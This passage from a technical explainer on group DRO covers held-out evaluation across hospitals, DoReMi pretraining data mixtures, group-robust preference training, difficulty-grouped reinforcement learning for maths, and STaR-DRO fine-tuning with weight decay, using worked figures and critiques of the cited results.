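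The guarantee weakens in proportion to the share of new cases that are unlike any training group. If the rest are a mixture of the training groups, overall accuracy is at least the worst-group accuracy multiplied by their share of the total. With a worst-group accuracy of 85% and 10% unfamiliar cases, overall accuracy is at least 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%.

A new group can also benefit because it contains the shortcut that the model was trained not to use. A bird classifier that no longer relies on the background may do better on birds in deserts, even though its training groups had only land and water backgrounds. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has proved it, and the UrbanCars results show that removing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another. Making the model ignore metal tokens will also not solve hospital C's problem if the cause is a new scanner.

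A familiar group name is weak evidence of similarity, as Jo and colleagues' test on blond men with glasses showed.

### How to hold out whole groups

A random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so it can't measure performance at a new hospital. To measure that, the training set has to exclude every patient from the hospitals used for testing. The same applies to camera sites or years if the model will be used on new ones.

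1. **Leave out each unit in turn.** *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, does this for every domain, with three runs each and group DRO among the methods. The split should reflect the change that matters. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains on intensive-care records from three regions of the United States and tests on the fourth. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that in earlier work with regional splits, ordinary models already transferred well, which left little room for a special method to help.
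2. **Choose the settings without the test unit.** If there are enough units, leave out a second one for validation. With four hospitals and 20 combinations of settings, this takes 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 runs to choose the settings and four more to train the final models. Koh and colleagues found that validation on separate domains worked as well as validation on the training domains, or better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite, perhaps because DomainBed has fewer domains and they differ more from each other. If there are only three or four very different units, it makes sense to try both.
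3. **Compare with ERM and with a model trained on the new unit.** A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC IV, so it seemed to transfer perfectly. A model trained on MIMIC IV scored 0.824, which shows how much the first model was missing. The comparison can also show that a group is difficult and not merely unfamiliar. In data on police stops in New York, Koh and colleagues found large differences in performance between racial groups and between locations, but training on the worst groups alone did not reduce them.
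4. **Report every unit separately, and treat the number of units as the sample size.** For kidney injury, ERM's results at the four intensive-care sources ranged from 0.683 to 0.856. The average is 0.79, with a standard error across sources of about 0.04, while the standard errors for the individual sources were at most 0.008. Many runs at four sources therefore say little about a fifth. Comparing two methods source by source is more precise: group DRO's average advantage on this task was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.003.
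5. **Check the pretraining data.** Leaving a domain out of fine-tuning does not make it new to a model that saw similar images in pretraining. This matters less if the domain in actual use will be equally familiar to the model.

If the model fails these tests, a small number of labels from the new site may help more than another training objective. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) measured how the value of outside data changes as a hospital collects more of its own. With very little local data, the outside model alone was best. With more, refitting the outside model to local patients was best. Once the hospital had plenty of data, the outside data added nothing.

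## Using group DRO with language models

In work on language models, groups are usually defined by the source, user or difficulty of the examples, rather than by a label combined with a misleading cue. Pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, uses sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Preference training, which adjusts a model to people's choices between answers, uses kinds of user. Reinforcement learning on maths problems uses levels of difficulty. Such a group can have a high loss because its examples are hard for any model, so correcting for difficulty matters more than it does on Waterbirds.

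The argument for strong weight decay may not apply to language models either, because it is about networks that fit every training example. A model that reads most of its training text only once can't do this. Each batch is new to it, so its training loss stays close to its held-out loss. This is an inference from how pretraining works, as the studies below did not compare each group's training and held-out losses at several strengths of weight decay. The closest measurement is for BERT on MultiNLI, where group DRO worked after three epochs but not after 20, without weight decay in either case.

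The inference is also weaker for small groups, because training may repeat their data many times while using the data from large groups only once. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* that the most advanced models increasingly train on repeated data. It therefore makes sense to count the passes over each group's data and compare the group's training loss with its held-out loss before deciding on weight decay.

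### Setting the mixture for pretraining

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much of each source a large model should read. They keep the group weights and discard the model that group DRO trains:

1. Train a small reference model on the existing mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, drawing equally from every source. The loss for a source is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text.
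3. Average the group weights over all the training steps.
4. Draw a new training set in those proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss from the proxy's because a high loss is a poor guide to where more data would help. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.5 per token on chat logs and 2.0 on encyclopaedia articles, and the reference model has 3.4 and 1.6. Ordinary group DRO would concentrate on the chat logs, although the reference model did hardly any better on them. The excess loss is 0.1 for the chat logs and 0.4 for the articles, so DoReMi shifts weight to the articles. Słowik and Bottou's general remedy for hard groups has the same form. In Xie and colleagues' test with 280-million-parameter models, using either the proxy's loss or the reference model's loss alone gave lower accuracy than using the difference.

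The algorithm only approximates this objective. Its weight update requires non-negative losses, so it counts the excess as zero on any token that the proxy predicts better than the reference model. If the proxy is worse by 0.5 on one token and better by 0.5 on the next, the true average excess is zero, but the algorithm records 0.25. A source can therefore gain weight just because the two models' predictions on it differ a lot.

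The main experiment used the Pile, a collection of 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. It used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of sources for training a model with 8 billion. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of ArXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the Pile's default mixture. It reached the final accuracy of the model trained on the default mixture after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Choosing the mixture took 8% as much compute as training the large model. The new mixture also improved text prediction on all 22 sources, including those whose share had been reduced.

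#### The model that group DRO trained

DoReMi's success does not show that group DRO trains good language models. Xie and colleagues also compared the proxy with ordinary models of the same size. The table gives each model's log-perplexity on the source it predicted worst, where lower is better.

| Model size | Ordinary training, default mixture | Group DRO proxy | Ordinary training, DoReMi mixture |
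|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

The larger proxy did worse than ordinary training on each of the 22 sources, so group DRO did not achieve its objective there. The proxy's mixture was still useful, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on it did worse than one trained on the mixture from the 280-million-parameter proxy. The two proxies also gave high weight to different sources of web text.

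Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy's performance suffers because the method scales each source's loss instead of drawing more text from sources with higher weights. With equal sampling, a source with 61% of the weight supplies only about 23 of the 512 sequences in a batch, which makes the updates noisy. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) supports this explanation. With a different method for setting mixtures, drawing each batch in the chosen proportions gave a much lower validation loss than weighting the losses.

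Equal sampling also makes the proxy repeat small sources. The proxy trains on about 105 billion tokens, 4.8 billion from each source. If the Pile has about 200 billion tokens, its smallest source, philosophy papers, has roughly half a billion, so the proxy trains on them about nine times. It is unknown whether nine passes are enough to cause harmful memorisation.

#### Later comparisons

Other researchers have found DoReMi less useful. Held and colleagues compared nine ways of setting the mixture on Dolma, a collection of 2.1 trillion tokens, using models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. They ran DoReMi with three reference mixtures and tested the models on coding, maths, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. A simple rule called UniMax did best overall, both when text was plentiful and when training had to repeat it.

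UniMax makes the shares as equal as possible, subject to a limit on how often training may repeat a source. Dolma, for example, has 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In a run of 100 billion tokens with no repeats allowed, Wikipedia's share can be at most 3.7%. In a run of 1.6 trillion tokens with two passes allowed, it can be at most about 0.5%. UniMax needs no extra training runs.

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. None of the existing methods they tested, including DoReMi, consistently achieved a lower average perplexity than drawing equally from every source. They attribute this to the methods' assumptions about how sources affect each other. DoReMi's weight update treats training on one source as if it helped the model predict only that source, but it often helps with others too.

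These comparisons don't directly contradict the original result, which used a larger final model and different data. Chen and colleagues also measured average performance, while DoReMi's objective concerns the worst source. But most people would use DoReMi to get a better model overall, and equal sampling and UniMax are better methods to try first for that.

*Sheared LLaMA* modifies DoReMi, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). It adjusts the data mixture while the main model trains, and it replaces the reference model with predictions of the loss that a model of a given size should reach on each source.

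### Preference training

Ramesh and colleagues (2024) applied the worst-group objective to people's preferences in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Each training example has a prompt, an answer that someone preferred and one they rejected. The loss on it is

−ln σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected)),

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Their method minimises the highest average loss over the groups of people, raising the weight of groups with a high cumulative loss. On opinion data from several countries, it improved results for the worst-off groups and reduced the imbalance between groups.

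Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, for every group. This removes some of the differences in difficulty that DoReMi has to correct for. But unlike the labels on bird photographs, preferences can differ between users for the same prompt. Suppose 90% of users prefer answer A, 10% prefer answer B, and the prompt does not reveal which kind of user is asking. Minimising the average loss gives losses of 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Group DRO gives 0.69 for both, so the model learns no preference. Regularisation cannot improve on that, because no single model can satisfy both groups.

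### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Panaganti and colleagues used group DRO when training Qwen3 models to solve maths problems. The model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. The baseline, group relative policy optimisation, makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average for that problem and less likely if it scored below. It shares the abbreviation GRPO with Ramesh and colleagues' method, but its "group" is the set of answers to one problem.

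The groups for group DRO come from the model's success rate, so nobody has to label them. Each time the model attempts a problem, it gives eight answers, and the system records whether at least one is correct (pass@8). The system averages these results over recent attempts to place the problem in one of ten difficulty groups, and the problem changes group as the model improves. The groups are crude at first because the average after one attempt can only be 0 or 1, which puts every problem in either the hardest or the easiest group.

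The study tested two uses of these groups separately:

- **Prompt-GDRO** keeps a running average of each group's loss and gives groups with a higher loss more weight in the updates.
- **Rollout-GDRO** changes how many answers the model writes for each problem, between two and 12, while keeping the average at four.

Rollout-GDRO is meant to reduce noise in the updates. In theory, the best number of answers per problem is proportional to the square root of the group's variance. Suppose half the problems have a variance of 1, half have a variance of 9, and the budget averages four answers per problem. The low-variance problems should then get two answers each and the high-variance problems six. The average noise is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 9/6 = 1.0, compared with 1.25 if every problem gets four.

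Neither method simply concentrates on the problems with the lowest success rate. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, none is above average, so the baseline gets no signal about which was better. With a success rate of 2%, this happens 92% of the time, so giving such problems more weight achieves little. The loss behind Prompt-GDRO is also only an indirect measure of difficulty. Before the model that wrote the answers is updated, their gains and losses cancel, leaving only a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO gave more weight to problems that the model could sometimes solve.

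The table gives average pass@8 on the test benchmarks.

| Model | Baseline | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 9% to 13% in relative terms, or five to seven percentage points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate them all somewhat.

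The main results are averages for each benchmark and do not include accuracy on the hardest group. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, the benchmark with the lowest scores, gives a rough indication. It rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points, or about one or two of the 60 questions in the two years' papers, so most of the improvement came from easier problems.

A small separate study did measure worst-group accuracy on the MATH benchmark, with one answer per problem. It was 33.9% for the baseline, 37.7% for group DRO with fixed classes of problem, and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. Group DRO with fixed classes therefore achieved two thirds of Prompt-GDRO's gain without the new grouping.

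These experiments do not test strong weight decay, and the listed training settings do not include a value for it. If each batch has 256 problems, a full run of 1,000 steps goes through the 14,100 training problems about 18 times. The model writes new responses on each pass, so it has no fixed text to memorise. It could still memorise the final answers, which would be worth checking for with held-out problems of the same difficulty.

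### Fine-tuning and weight decay

*STaR-DRO* is the only one of these language-model studies to treat weight decay as part of the robustness method. The task is to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians, for example as shared decision-making. The groups are nine codes with 26 to 930 annotations each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models for three epochs on 1,268 sentences.

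With three sentences in a batch, most groups are missing from any given update, so the loss of a single batch says little about which groups are hard. The method therefore changes the usual algorithm in four ways:

- It keeps a running average of each group's loss.
- It divides these averages by the mean for the groups in the current batch, so that high losses from early in training do not dominate.
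- It uses an update rule that can set a group's weight to exactly zero, whereas the standard rule keeps every weight positive.
- It converts the weights into multipliers of at least 1, so that only groups with more than an equal share of the weight get extra emphasis.

In a typical run, the two hardest groups each had about 24.5% of the weight, compared with an equal share of 11.1%. With the default settings, this gives each group a multiplier of about 4.4. A group with less than an equal share keeps a multiplier of 1. Easy groups still lose influence because the final loss is divided by the sum of the multipliers. In a batch with one hard sentence and two easy ones, each easy sentence's share of the loss falls from 33% to 16%.

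The F1 scores for the nine codes were as follows.

| Llama model | Plain fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3B | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8B | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70B | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard group DRO lowered the score for the three smaller models and raised it for the largest. The new method beat plain fine-tuning on every model except the smallest, where it was slightly worse, although the paper claims a gain at every size. The gains are one or two points, and the tables don't show how much results varied between runs.

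The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 3B model. The table gives the change in F1 compared with plain fine-tuning, and the average validation loss for rare and frequent groups.

| Method | Change in F1, codes | Loss, rare groups | Loss, frequent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 0.313 | 0.358 |
| Standard group DRO | −2.1 | 0.286 | 0.332 |
| STaR-DRO | +1.1 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
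| Without the multipliers | −0.6 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Without the running average | +0.1 | 0.298 | 0.335 |
| Without dividing by the mean | +0.3 | 0.308 | 0.341 |

Each part seems to help, but standard group DRO did just as well on the rare groups. The new method did better only on the frequent groups, which also had higher loss under plain fine-tuning. This differs from Waterbirds, where the worst group is the rarest. The study does not report F1 for each group, so it is unclear how much the labels improved for the worst group.

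#### How strong the decay was

Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss of all nine groups, by between 0.016 and 0.068. It also narrowed the range of losses across groups, from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. *STaR-DRO* concludes that robust training works best with strong regularisation, and advises setting λ between 0.05 and 0.15. The paper lists only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as tuned values, so its recommendation above 0.1 is a guess.

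The comparison used one model and did not repeat the change in λ with plain fine-tuning, so it can't show that decay helps because of the robust objective. In the 2019 experiments, the main evidence for this was that strong decay helped group DRO and harmed ERM.

A decay of 0.1 is also very weak in this setting. With AdamW, a peak learning rate of 0.0002 that falls gradually to zero, and about 1,270 steps, λ = 0.1 would shrink the weights by a little over 1% over the run, compared with about two thirds for the strong setting on Waterbirds. Shrinking the weights by 1% seems unlikely to stop a model from memorising its training data, and ordinary variation between two runs may explain the difference. The agreement between the nine groups adds little evidence, because they all share one model.

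λ would have to be about 10 to match the shrinkage on Waterbirds. Decay this strong may do less damage here than it did to BERT, because the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices whose combined effect starts at zero. Decaying these matrices pulls the model back towards its pretrained state rather than away from it, as decaying all of BERT's weights does. Nobody has tested whether such strong decay helps group DRO with LoRA.

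#### When to switch on the robust objective

The researchers used plain fine-tuning for the first epoch and the robust objective for the other two, and they used the same schedule for standard group DRO. Early in training every group has a high loss, so the ranking of groups is unreliable. Delaying the robust objective is reasonable if the model is still far from fitting its data after one epoch. If the model already fits the data closely by then, the robust objective has little loss left to act on. The group training losses should therefore determine when to switch.

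The group weights show whether the settings are sensible. With a very aggressive setting, two of the nine groups held more than 94% of the weight. With a very weak one, each group held between 9% and 11%, so training was almost the same as plain fine-tuning. *STaR-DRO* recommends tracking the effective number of groups, exp(−Σ q_g ln q_g), which is nine when the weights are equal and one when a single group has all the weight. The effective number was about 6.4 with the default settings.
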